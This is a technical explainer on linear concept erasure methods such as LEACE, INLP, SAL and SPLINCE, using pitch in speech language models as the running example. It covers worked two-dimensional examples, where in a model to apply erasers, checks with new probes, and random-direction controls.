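r(x) = x − s · (w·(x − μ)) / (w·s)

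The eraser measures pitch along w and subtracts it along s, and these are usually different directions. The entries of s show which coordinates vary with pitch. The entries of w can also be large for coordinates that do not vary with pitch, if they help the probe cancel interference in the others.

The argument works for any weighted sum of coordinates, and Belrose and colleagues prove that the same eraser is optimal for every distance defined by an inner product. A researcher therefore does not have to decide which coordinates matter most. If the rest of the network were linear, LEACE would change its output less, in mean square, than any other affine edit that erases the feature. Later layers aren't linear, so this is only approximately true, and the approximation is best for small edits.

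### An example in two dimensions

An example adapted from the appendix of the LEACE paper shows why the two directions differ. Let a, b and c be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The hidden state is x = (a + b, a), and pitch is z = b + c. Here b is the part of pitch that the network retains, c is the part it has lost, and a is something unrelated, such as which vowel the speaker is pronouncing. Then μ = 0 and

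Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], s = (1, 0), Var(z) = 2

The probe's weights are w = Σ⁻¹s = (1, −1), so it predicts x₁ − x₂, which equals b, with an R² of 0.5. The second coordinate doesn't predict pitch on its own, but subtracting it from the first coordinate removes the a term.

Since w·s = 1, LEACE subtracts x₁ − x₂ from the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. The point (x₁, x₂) therefore becomes (x₂, x₂), or equivalently, (a + b, a) becomes (a, a). R² falls to 0, and the mean squared change is 1, the average of b².

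Projecting orthogonally to s also brings R² to 0, but the mean squared change to the representation is 2, because the projection sets the whole first coordinate to zero and so removes a from it along with b. Removing the probe's own direction gives a mean squared change of only 0.5, but both coordinates become (x₁ + x₂)/2, or a + b/2. They still contain b, so a new probe has an R² of 0.1.

### The general formula

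With several features or classes, the covariances form a matrix Σ_xz with one column for each. The LEACE formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ Π W (x − μ)

W is the whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2), which rescales the hidden states so that every direction has variance 1 and no two perpendicular directions are correlated. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of WΣ_xz. W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which reverses the whitening. If some directions have no variance, Σ has no inverse, so W is computed from the pseudoinverse of Σ instead.

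In the example, W = [[2, −1], [−1, 3]] / √5. For the hidden state (2, 1), the steps are:

1. Centre it by subtracting the mean. The mean is zero, so it stays at (2, 1).
2. Whiten it by multiplying by W, which gives about (1.34, 0.45).
3. Project it onto Ws, which is about (0.89, −0.45). The component in that direction has length 1, so the projection is (0.89, −0.45).
4. Unwhiten the projection, which gives (1, 0).
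5. Subtract this from the original hidden state, leaving (1, 1).

Whitening makes "uncorrelated" and "perpendicular" mean the same thing, so the smallest edit in whitened coordinates is an orthogonal projection. In the original coordinates, LEACE is an oblique projection, which moves points along s at a slant to the space they land in. With one feature, the formula reduces to the one derived above.

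LEACE removes one direction for pitch, two for pitch and energy together, and at most k − 1 for k classes. Fitting it requires only means and covariances, which a researcher can accumulate batch by batch without storing the hidden states. Once fitted, it can be applied without labels. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies by removing one direction. Linear classifiers then identified gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

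### Other ways to erase a feature

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the loop of probing and deleting that Elazar and colleagues used for amnesic probing. For regression, each round fits a probe and deletes its direction from the representation.

In the two-dimensional example, INLP's first round leaves an R² of 0.1 and puts the hidden states on a single line. The second round deletes that line, so every hidden state becomes (0, 0). This erases a, which had nothing to do with pitch. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues prove in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) that INLP does not generally find the smallest set of directions for regression, because it starts with the probe's direction rather than the covariance.

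When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. After INLP, a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common label. INLP remains useful for reproducing older studies, but its extra projections make a change in the model's behaviour harder to attribute to the erased feature.

Mean projection removes the difference between two class means with a single orthogonal projection. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, compared it with INLP for removing gender from word vectors. INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds, and it had seemed to improve the vectors' agreement with human judgements of word similarity. But adding random projections after mean projection produced the same improvement, so the gain had little to do with gender.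 Mean projection suits a quick test of a two-class feature, but outliers can distort the means, and the more robust version based on medians takes a lot of computation in high dimensions.

Spectral attribute removal (SAL) extends the idea to many classes and to continuous features. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) apply a singular value decomposition to the covariance matrix Σ_xz and project out the directions that covary most with the feature. Removing all directions with nonzero covariance guarantees linear guardedness. With two classes, this is the same as mean projection, and with one continuous feature, it is the orthogonal projection in the example.

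Unlike LEACE, SAL doesn't need an estimate of Σ, which has more than eight million distinct entries for hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Shao and colleagues also report that SAL works with relatively few labels. SAL's projection is orthogonal, so it never lengthens a vector, whereas LEACE can, as when it sends (0, 1) to (1, 1). At certain layers of some language models, Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE made the hidden states grow until the output was no longer a number. They solved this by blending LEACE with SAL's projection. The blend still satisfies Ps = 0, because any weighted average of two matrices that satisfy it does too.

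R-LACE, the method in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treats erasure as a game in which a linear predictor is trained to recover the feature and an orthogonal projection, limited to a chosen number of directions, is trained to prevent this. For regression, the solution is again to delete the covariance direction. For classification there is no formula, so the method alternates gradient steps between the predictor and the projection. R-LACE suits researchers who want an orthogonal projection of a fixed size tuned to one classification loss. On the gender task, it brought prediction accuracy close to chance with a small edit, but LEACE reached chance and was about 100 times faster.

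LEACE can also remove information about features related to the one it erases. If a task label y has covariance t with the hidden state, LEACE changes that covariance to t − s(w·t)/(w·s). The covariance stays the same only if the pitch probe's prediction is uncorrelated with y, which is unlikely if y is sarcasm and sarcastic voices are lower-pitched. SPLINCE (also called SPLICE), introduced in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025), avoids this change by finding the smallest edit that satisfies both Ps = 0 and Pt = t.

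The table applies these methods to the two-dimensional example. For SPLINCE, the task label is a + b, which is also the first coordinate.

| Eraser | Hidden state afterwards | R² for pitch | Mean squared change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | 0 | 1 |
| SAL, or R-LACE for regression | (0, x₂) | 0 | 2 |
| INLP, one round | both (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0 | 3 |
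| SPLINCE | (2x₂, x₂) | 0 | 2 |

Holsteg and colleagues prove that a new linear classifier trained without regularisation on the edited hidden states makes the same predictions whether the edit was done with LEACE, SAL or SPLINCE. All three methods delete the same direction, and the new classifier can compensate for their other differences. But a test of whether the network uses a feature keeps the later layers frozen, so they can't adjust to these differences, and the choice of method can change the test's result.

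Suppose the later layers output the first coordinate, a + b. An edit that tests whether they use pitch should remove b and leave a in place, as LEACE does. SAL changes the output to 0, which would make pitch seem more important than it is. If the later layers instead output the second coordinate, they don't use pitch, but two rounds of INLP would still change the output and suggest that they do.

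SPLINCE changes the first output to 2a, which preserves the covariance with the task label by doubling the contribution of something other than pitch. Holsteg and colleagues got a similar result when they edited the last layer of Llama 2 7B to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In the original model, one unit of factual gender multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. The figure was 12.1 after LEACE, 5.9 after SAL and 24.3 after SPLINCE.

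Holsteg and colleagues argue that SPLINCE may also make a more precise edit for studying how a model works. That is doubtful if the protected label is the one the model is being tested on, because the eraser could strengthen other cues to sarcasm and hide the effect of losing pitch. It makes more sense to protect a different feature, such as energy, while erasing pitch, although Holsteg and colleagues report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers. SPLINCE is best suited to the use they demonstrate, keeping a model accurate at its task after an unwanted feature is removed.

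If the true label is available for every input while the model runs, an even smaller edit is possible. EleutherAI's oracle version of LEACE regresses the hidden state on the feature itself, rather than on the probe's prediction, and keeps the residual. LEACE's mean squared change is 1/R² times the oracle version's, or about three times as large for a pitch probe with an R² of 0.31.

The smaller edit is risky because the eraser takes the label as an input. In the example, the oracle version turns the first coordinate into a + (b − c)/2. The difference between the two coordinates is then zero when pitch is +2 or −2 and nonzero when pitch is 0, a distinction that could not be determined from the original hidden state. EleutherAI found that neural networks trained on data edited this way often extracted the feature better than networks trained on the original data, and suggests using this version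 only with frozen models. Ordinary LEACE can't add information about the feature because its output depends only on the hidden state.

### What the guarantee leaves out

LEACE's guarantee applies only to the data used to fit it. New recordings will have slightly different means and covariances, so a linear probe may still be able to read some pitch from them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a linear probe trained and scored on the fitting data will always perform at chance, so its failure is no evidence that the feature is gone from other data. Researchers usually check held-out recordings as well, but that check tests only the kind of probe they train.

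The guarantee also does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose that after erasure one coordinate is always +2 or −2 for high voices and +1 or −1 for low ones, with both signs equally likely. The means are equal, so every linear probe fails, but the absolute value, which a network's later layers can easily compute, identifies the voice perfectly. In real word vectors, after INLP had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. With mean projection, the corresponding accuracy was 81.6%.

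A model whose answers stay the same after LEACE could therefore still be using pitch in a nonlinear form. Several groups have tried to erase nonlinear forms too. Shao and colleagues map the hidden states into a larger space of nonlinear features and apply SAL there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, object that this stops only linear probes in the new space from recovering the feature. Their eraser, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to reduce a measure of dependence that reaches zero only when the output and the feature are statistically independent.

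*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves a guarantee against all readers. The method trains an encoder whose output should be independent of the feature, and a decoder that rebuilds the hidden state from that output and the feature's value. The guarantee requires perfect reconstruction and perfect independence, which training may not reach. The theory also covers only features with discrete values.

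These methods are harder to use for testing a frozen model, because the next layer was trained on hidden states in their original form, not on the new code that an encoder produces. With Simai and colleagues' decoder, a researcher could avoid this problem by dividing pitch into bins, decoding every hidden state with the same bin, and passing the results to the next layer. The researcher would then also need to control for the disturbance caused by any reconstruction error.

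Nonlinear erasure can also remove too much other information for the test to be useful. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes an eraser that makes a feature harder to recover as it keeps fewer dimensions. Belrose and colleagues suspect that there is no practical way to stop every nonlinear probe from recovering a feature without damaging the rest of the representation, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. LEACE is a reasonable first choice for testing whether a network uses a feature, because it changes the representation only slightly and its limits are clear.

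After LEACE, a feature can still be linearly readable within part of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues noted this problem in the INLP paper, with the example that gender could be unreadable across a whole dataset of biographies but readable among the nurses. Suppose that sarcastic readings average two semitones lower than sincere ones, with a standard deviation of one semitone in each group. If the hidden state contains only the pitch in semitones, with 4 added for sarcastic readings, its covariance with pitch over all the recordings is zero, so LEACE would leave it unchanged. Within either group, however, a linear probe could predict pitch perfectly.

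He and colleagues prove that when a two-class task label and a two-class feature are associated, no eraser can hide the feature both overall and within each task class while preserving a linear signal for the task. They tested LEACE on four image models with 85 pairs of face attributes, and in all four the erased attribute remained detectable within task classes. Their variant, TC-LEACE, equalises the feature's class means within each task class rather than overall. This leaves the feature predictable from the task label, but it prevents linear probes from distinguishing, for example, high from low voices among the sarcastic recordings used to fit the eraser.

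## Erasing the feature inside a running model and checking that it is gone

The LEACE formula edits one set of hidden states, but a speech language model computes many. Every layer has a hidden state for each slice of audio and each word piece of the prompt and answer. If a researcher edits too few of them, the model can still get the pitch from the others, and its answers may stay the same even if it relies on pitch.

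### One layer or every layer

Erasing pitch at a single layer tests whether later layers use the pitch information normally present there. A researcher can map where the feature matters by repeating the edit at each layer in turn. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues did this for parts of speech in BERT, which has 12 layers. Erasure with LEACE changed word prediction little until layer 8 and worsened it most at layer 11. INLP, which removed far more dimensions, had its largest effect at layer 6.

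Later layers can rebuild a feature after it is erased at one layer. Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech at one layer of BERT and trained new probes on every later layer. After edits to any of the first seven layers, the new probes scored only 6 to 13 percentage points below their normal accuracy. After edits to later layers, the gap was 17 to 46 points. The words were not masked in this experiment, and linear erasure leaves nonlinear traces of a word's identity, from which later layers can probably recover its part of speech. When the word was masked, erasing part of speech at layer 2 kept accuracy between 33% and 42% in all later layers, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common answer. In a speech model, traces of the speaker's identity could help later layers rebuild the average pitch of a voice.

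The eraser's position within the layer also matters. Belrose and colleagues edit the input of each layer just after normalisation. In most current language models, normalisation produces a modified copy of the vector, and the layer adds its output to the original. Editing the copy at one layer leaves the pitch in the original, where the next layer can read it, so this placement requires an edit at every layer. A researcher who wants to edit only one layer should edit the original vector.

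The output can also recover without the feature coming back. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that models of several families and sizes also compensated for the loss of a single attention head, although the compensation was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts.

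Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and found later components that push against the main signal even in the unmodified model. Of the 81 later components they selected, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, so the model appears to repair itself. If pitch has similar opposing components, the change in a model's answers will understate how much pitch contributed. A new probe would not reveal this, because the pitch is gone, and editing more layers would not prevent it.

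### Audio positions or every position

Attention lets each position read from earlier ones, so when a written question follows the audio, the question's positions can copy pitch from the audio positions in early layers. If a researcher erases pitch only at the audio positions and only from layer 16 onwards, copies made in earlier layers remain, and the model can use them to answer. This is a realistic concern because Ryu and Yanaka could read the direction of acoustic changes from the answer position by about layer 5.

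Editing the audio positions at every layer, starting with the connector's output, keeps the question's positions from receiving pitch in a form that a linear probe can read. Those positions could still receive a nonlinear trace of pitch and convert it into a form the probe can read, so editing every position is safer.

But it also makes fitting harder, because the eraser needs labelled examples from every kind of position it will edit, and a word piece in the question has no pitch of its own. One solution is to label it with the average and range of pitch in the recording. Elazar and colleagues faced a similar problem with BERT's special tokens, which mark the start and end of the text. They had not fitted their eraser on those tokens, so they left them unedited, but information can pass through unedited positions.

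### The prompt pass or every generated token

The model processes the whole prompt in one pass, then makes another pass for each further word piece of its answer. Later passes reuse the keys and values (the vectors that attention reads) stored from earlier positions. An eraser active during the prompt pass therefore continues to have an effect, because the stored vectors were computed from edited hidden states. If the eraser were switched on only when the answer begins, the vectors stored from the prompt would still contain the unerased pitch information, and every later pass could read it.

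Each new word piece also gets its own hidden states. If the eraser does not edit them, the model can rebuild pitch in them from whatever traces remain, so for a long answer the eraser needs to run on every pass. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher can avoid the issue by comparing the model's scores for the possible first word pieces, such as "yes" and "no", because those scores come from the prompt pass alone.

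### Fitting the erasers in sequence

Belrose and colleagues warn that a feature may not be fully erased if you fit an eraser to each layer's hidden states from a single run of the unmodified model and then switch all the erasers on together. The edit at layer 1 changes the hidden states at layer 2, so the eraser for layer 2 receives data unlike the data it was fitted to.

A small example shows how this can fail completely. Let z be +1 for high voices and −1 for low ones, with both equally common. At layer 1 the hidden state is (z, e), where e is ±2 for high voices and ±1 for low ones, with random signs. The next layer keeps the first number and takes the absolute value of the second. In the unmodified model, layer 2 therefore holds (1, 2) for high voices and (−1, 1) for low ones. An eraser fitted to these two points deletes the direction (2, 1) that joins them, which moves both to their midpoint,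 (0, 1.5).

When both erasers are on, the first sets z to its average, 0, and leaves e unchanged because e has no covariance with z. Layer 2 then holds (0, 2) for high voices and (0, 1) for low ones, which differ in the direction (0, 1). The second eraser removes a different direction, producing (−0.2, 1.9) for high voices and (0.2, 1.1) for low ones, so a linear probe can still separate them perfectly.

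Concept scrubbing, the procedure that Belrose and colleagues propose, avoids this by fitting each eraser to hidden states that the earlier erasers have already changed:

1. Compute the hidden states of the fitting data at the first layer to be edited.
2. Fit an eraser to them and save it.
3. Apply the eraser to the same hidden states immediately.
4. Run the edited hidden states through the next layer.
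5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last layer, then run the model on the test data with all the saved erasers in place.

In the example, the second eraser would now be fitted to (0, 2) and (0, 1), and would move both to (0, 1.5).

The procedure takes more storage or more computation than fitting all the erasers at once. Belrose and colleagues saved every hidden state before moving to the next layer, which took up to 500 gigabytes for a sample of about four million word pieces. Rerunning the model from the start for each layer avoids this storage, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers. The erasers themselves are small, and the method's software library, *concept erasure* on PyPI, lets a researcher discard the large covariance matrix once the eraser is computed.

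Belrose and colleagues used concept scrubbing to remove part of speech from seven text models. The prediction loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Pythia 12B's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a model that predicts from word frequencies alone. Losing only part of speech should not make a model that bad, so the edits probably damaged other computations too. Erasing pitch and energy removes two directions per layer, far fewer than erasing part of speech does, so it should do less damage. Belrose and colleagues say that concept scrubbing still needs testing on narrower features.

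### The mean term

LEACE subtracts the part of x − μ that predicts pitch, where μ is the mean hidden state in the fitting data. If a researcher leaves out μ, the eraser becomes

r₀(x) = x − s · (w·x) / (w·s)

Without the mean term, the output differs from the full eraser's by the constant vector s · (w·μ) / (w·s). Adding a constant does not change any covariance, so pitch remains linearly guarded and a probe scores the same either way. But the constant shifts every hidden state, which may change the output of the frozen layers that follow.

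The two-dimensional example used to derive LEACE has Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], s = (1, 0) and a mean of zero. If the mean is μ = (3, 1) instead, the probe's weights are still w = (1, −1), so w·s = 1 and w·μ = 2. The full eraser subtracts x₁ − x₂ − 2 from the first coordinate. Without the mean term, it subtracts x₁ − x₂, which lowers the first coordinate of every hidden state by a further 2. The component that needed to be removed has a standard deviation of only 1. Leaving out the mean raises the mean squared change from 1 to 5, and four-fifths of that change comes from a constant shift unrelated to differences in pitch.

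The shift also biases the model toward low voices. In this example, x₁ − x₂ is 3 for high voices and 1 for low ones. The full eraser sets it to 2 for everyone, halfway between them. Without the mean term, the eraser sets it to 0, which is lower than for any real voice, so later layers that use x₁ − x₂ would respond as if every speaker had an impossibly deep voice.

Ahmad and colleagues measure the dose of such an edit on a scale where +1 is a signal's original value, −1 is its value for a contrasting input, and 0 is the midpoint. The full eraser gives a dose of 0. Leaving out the mean gives −2 for a high voice and +2 for a low one. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, the response of later components was nearly linear between −1 and +1 but levelled off beyond −1, so a large dose may not show how the model behaves in its normal range.

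Published comparisons do not isolate how much the shift raises the loss. SAL, which has no mean term, raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24 bits per byte, compared with 1.73 for LEACE. But SAL also uses an orthogonal projection, which could account for some or all of the difference.

The right mean depends on the kind of position. Audio and text positions can have quite different average hidden states, even though both pass through the same layers. Suppose the eraser above was fitted on audio, with mean (3, 1), and the text positions have mean (1, 1). At the text positions, w·x averages 0, but the eraser uses the audio average of 2, so it raises the first coordinate of an average text vector from 1 to 3, the audio value. Billa left out the mean term because the audio mean made the models collapse when they generated text.

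In this example, leaving out the mean fixes the text positions but shifts the audio positions by 2. Using a separate mean for each kind of position would avoid both problems. If the pitch directions also differ between audio and text, each kind of position needs its own eraser. Editing only the audio positions is simpler, but leaves the gaps described earlier. A similar mismatch can occur within the audio, because an eraser fitted only on voiced slices will also edit silence and sounds such as *s*, whose average hidden state may be quite different.

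### Training a new probe on unseen recordings

After installing the erasers, the researcher should check whether pitch can still be read. The original probe is no use for this. If it is the least-squares probe that defines the eraser, its output after erasure is always

w·r(x) = w·x − w·(x − μ) = w·μ

After erasure, the old probe gives the same output for every recording, so it would fail even if pitch were easy to read in another direction. The check therefore needs a new probe, trained on hidden states from the running model with every eraser in place. It also needs recordings that the erasers were not fitted on, because LEACE already guarantees that a linear probe will fail on the fitting data.

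In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) fitted the eraser, trained the new probe and tested that probe on three separate sets of data. They studied BERT's representations of short biographies and layer 11 of HuBERT, a speech model trained without transcripts. The table gives the new probe's accuracy after they removed either the directions LEACE found or those an ordinary linear classifier used.

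| Feature | Most common class | Before erasure | After LEACE | After removing a classifier's directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender (BERT) | 53.5% | 99.1% | 58.6% | 98.7% |
| Profession (BERT) | 30.0% | 74.7% | 30.0% | 63.8% |
| Speech sound (HuBERT) | 7.8% | 87.8% | 29.6% | 85.6% |
| Speaker (HuBERT) | 2.7% | 79.9% | 54.4% | 63.0% |

Of the five methods compared, LEACE performed best overall, judged by how well each captured the feature and how little it affected other features. But it left a lot of information about speech sounds and speakers in HuBERT. Two simpler methods based on class means or covariances, which delete the same directions as LEACE, left almost exactly as much.

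Leakage was high for speakers because Naowarat and colleagues fitted the eraser on 40 people and tested it on 40 others, whose voices differ in other ways. The leakage disappeared when they fitted the eraser on the data used to train the probe, so a check on the same data would not have revealed it. Fitting the eraser on 1,172 speakers while still removing 40 directions reduced the probe's accuracy only to 39.7%. Removing 500 directions reduced it to 6.9% but raised the error rate for speech sounds from 12.4% to 17.1%.

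Naowarat and colleagues leave pitch and energy for future work. Pitch should generalise better than speaker identity, because 200 hertz is the same pitch for every speaker. But a network may represent pitch partly through the speaker's identity, so the eraser should be fitted on many speakers, and the new probe should be tested on speakers who were not used to fit the eraser or train the probe.

Erasure also works less well on new data when the eraser is fitted on too few examples. He and colleagues show that for a clear two-class feature and whitened hidden states, the squared difference between the class means that remains on new data grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the length of the hidden state and n is the number of fitting examples. For d = 4,096 and 80,000 slices of audio, the ratio is about 0.05, though the effective ratio is higher because slices from one speaker resemble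 each other. With 1,000 recordings averaged into one vector each, the ratio is about 4, and an eraser fitted on them is likely to leave much of the feature in new data.

### More than one set of readable directions

The gender results also show that a feature can have more than one location. Naowarat and colleagues found that a probe given only the direction used by the linear classifier identified gender with 99.3% accuracy, and a probe given only the component LEACE removes did equally well. Removing the classifier's direction left gender almost fully readable, but removing the LEACE component brought accuracy close to chance.

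If a researcher deletes the direction a pitch probe uses and the model's answers don't change, the result shows very little, because the model may be using pitch information from other directions. For the same reason, predicting pitch well isn't enough to call a direction the model's pitch direction. A high probe score inside a set of directions shows that the feature is there, but it takes a low score outside the set to show that linear probes can't find it elsewhere.

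### Pitch that remains within each class of the task

A new probe trained on all the recordings together can still miss pitch that is readable among the sarcastic recordings or among the sincere ones. The proof that He and colleagues published in November 2026, which shows when this is unavoidable for two-class features, extends to pitch. The covariance between the hidden states and pitch has one part from differences within the classes and another from the difference between them. If LEACE makes the total zero, the two parts must cancel:

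(1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ = −q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of sarcastic recordings, c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between the hidden states and pitch within the sincere and sarcastic recordings, p₀ and p₁ are the average pitches of the two classes, and μ₀ and μ₁ are their mean hidden states after erasure. If sarcastic voices are lower-pitched on average and the hidden states still separate the classes linearly, the right side is not zero, so pitch must remain linearly readable within at least one class.

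He and colleagues measured this on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the feature to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which is much more common in patients with that diagnosis. After LEACE, the best probe could still detect a tube among new patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771, where guessing gives 0.5. Logistic regression reached 0.606. Part of its score above 0.5 came from fitting the eraser on limited data. When they instead fitted the eraser on the embeddings they tested, logistic regression scored only 0.564 in one diagnosis class and 0.530 in the other.

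Their tests on photographs of faces show that a linear check can miss a lot, even when the data isn't divided by class. Across four image models, linear probes detected an erased attribute in new photographs with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. These figures may not carry over to pitch in speech, because they come from image models and two-class features.

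For a sarcasm test, the researcher should therefore also train and score probes separately on the sincere and the sarcastic recordings. If pitch remains readable within a class, the researcher could erase it there too. But if the two classes differ in average pitch, erasing it both overall and within each class would force them to have the same mean hidden state. Accuracy on sarcasm could then fall because the eraser had also removed cues that came from the words.

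### What to report

A published test should report the R² for pitch before and after erasure at every layer, including the layers the researcher did not edit, because a single figure for the whole model could hide a layer where pitch returns. It should report these values for both a ridge regression and a small neural network, on new speakers, and separately for audio and text positions. If the task has classes, it should also report the R² within each class.

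The report should also state which layers, positions and passes the erasers edited, whether the researcher fitted them in sequence, and how many speakers the fitting data contained. It should say whether the erasers included a mean term and, if so, which positions the mean came from. If ridge regression still predicts pitch after erasure, unchanged answers do not show that the model ignores pitch. If only the neural network probe can still predict pitch, unchanged answers suggest at most that the model does not depend on the linearly readable part.

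## Controls that separate the erased feature from general damage

A new probe can confirm that an eraser removed pitch, but not that it removed only pitch. Suppose a speech model's accuracy at detecting sarcasm falls from 65% to 58% with the eraser on. The model may have been using pitch, or the eraser may have removed something else the model needs or pushed the hidden states outside the range that later layers can handle. The drop alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so the researcher has to compare it with the effect of other edits, or of the same edit on other tasks.

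### An equal number of random directions

The simplest control is to delete as many randomly chosen directions as the erasure removes. Elazar and colleagues included this control in amnesic probing because almost any edit to a hidden state can lower performance. If the random deletion does less harm than erasing the feature, the erased directions mattered more than typical ones. If it does as much harm or more, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the feature.

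In BERT, both coarse and fine-grained part-of-speech tags passed this test. The fine-grained tags sort words into 45 classes and separate singular from plural nouns. Erasing them cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 12.3%, while the random edit cut it to 56.5%. The starting accuracy was high because BERT's input included the word it had to predict.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with INLP, then tried two more precise erasers. The table gives word-prediction accuracy for the fine-grained tags.

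| Eraser | Directions removed | Tags erased | Random directions removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INLP, original study | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| INLP, repeated | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

In the repeated INLP experiment, erasing the tags lowered BERT's accuracy by 80 percentage points, but an edit that didn't target the tags lowered it by 89. This result doesn't show whether BERT uses the tags, because both edits left so little of the hidden state that the comparison is uninformative.

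The random edit did more harm because it removed more dimensions than the INLP edit it was supposed to match. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so deleting 765 random directions leaves only three. INLP's 765 directions overlapped, and deleting them reduced the number of independent dimensions in the test data by 617, from 739 to 122. For another feature, the grammatical role of each word, the control deleted 779 random directions, more than the number of dimensions, and accuracy was 4.7%. Always giving the same common word would presumably get that score, and the control for fine-grained tags scored barely higher.

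INLP needed more rounds in the replication than in the original study, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute to random factors such as its starting weights. Whether the test supported the claim that the network uses the feature therefore depended on the number of rounds.

Erasing the tags with LEACE caused a 23-point drop, compared with 0.1 for the random control. BERT's output clearly depends on something in the directions that LEACE removed, and the loss of 45 dimensions can't explain the drop. These results come from a single run, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report similar results in other runs, and the gap is far too large for small variations to matter.

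Erasing coarse tags with INLP lowered performance by 32 points in the original study. Erasing them with LEACE, a better eraser, lowered it by 4 points, compared with 0.2 for the random control. INLP probably did a lot of unrelated damage. It may also have removed traces of the tags that LEACE leaves behind in nonlinear form, so the true effect could be larger than 4 points.

If the network uses the erased feature, accuracy should also fall most where that feature helps prediction most. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, erasing coarse part-of-speech tags with INLP cut BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, while erasing random directions left it at 73%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%, and erasing random directions caused about half that drop. This makes sense if BERT uses the tags, because knowing that the hidden word is a conjunction leaves only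 a few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. General damage would be unlikely to produce the same pattern.

Random controls are also needed to compare layers. At each layer of BERT, Elazar and colleagues measured how much more harm came from erasing coarse part-of-speech tags than from removing random directions. When BERT could see the word, the difference was largest at layer 11, at 41 points. Belrose and colleagues also found the largest effect of LEACE at layer 11, although linear probes predicted the tags best from earlier layers. They argue that INLP's peak effect, at layer 6, is hard to attribute to part of speech because that edit removes 360 dimensions.

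### Random directions matched for size

Comparing an erasure with the removal of an equal number of random directions can miss damage that accompanies erasing the feature. When Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte and SAL raised it to 3.24, while random erasure left it unchanged. Both methods remove the same number of directions, so the same control applies to both, and both easily pass it. But SAL increases the loss about two and a half times as much as LEACE does, and leaves the model worse than one that predicts from word frequencies alone (2.90). Belrose and colleagues conclude that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of part of speech.

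Deleting a random direction also usually changes the hidden state much less than erasing a real feature does. For a single feature, LEACE's mean squared change is ‖s‖²/(w·s), where s holds the covariances with the feature and w holds the probe's weights. Deleting one random direction from a hidden state of d numbers removes, on average, 1/d of the total variance, which is 0.024% when d is 4,096. If LEACE's edit for pitch amounts to 2% of the variance, its mean squared change is about 82 times that of the random edit, so it would be unsurprising if the random edit had no effect.

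Erasing a random direction can remove much less of the hidden state than erasing a learned one. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned directions carried 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance in five text representations, while random directions averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%. Each learned direction carried more than any of 500 random ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that its control matches the number of directions, the layers and the operation, but not the share of the hidden state removed, so it can't separate the effect of one specific direction from that of any direction the model uses heavily.

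One solution is to enlarge the random edit. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) does this for a direction removed from the early layers of the model Chameleon-7B. It rescales the edit for each of 20 random directions so that every hidden state moves as far as it does under the real edit. The effect was 15.2 percentage points for the real direction and −1.9 on average for the random ones, with a standard deviation of 3.6. None of the 20 had an effect close to that of the real direction, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the result.

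Rescaling the random edit may give later layers values they never received in training. To make the edit 82 times as large in mean square, the researcher must subtract about nine times the hidden state's component along the random direction, which turns a component of 1 into −8. This makes the control harsher than the real edit, so the result is strong evidence if the real edit still does more harm, but hard to interpret if it doesn't.

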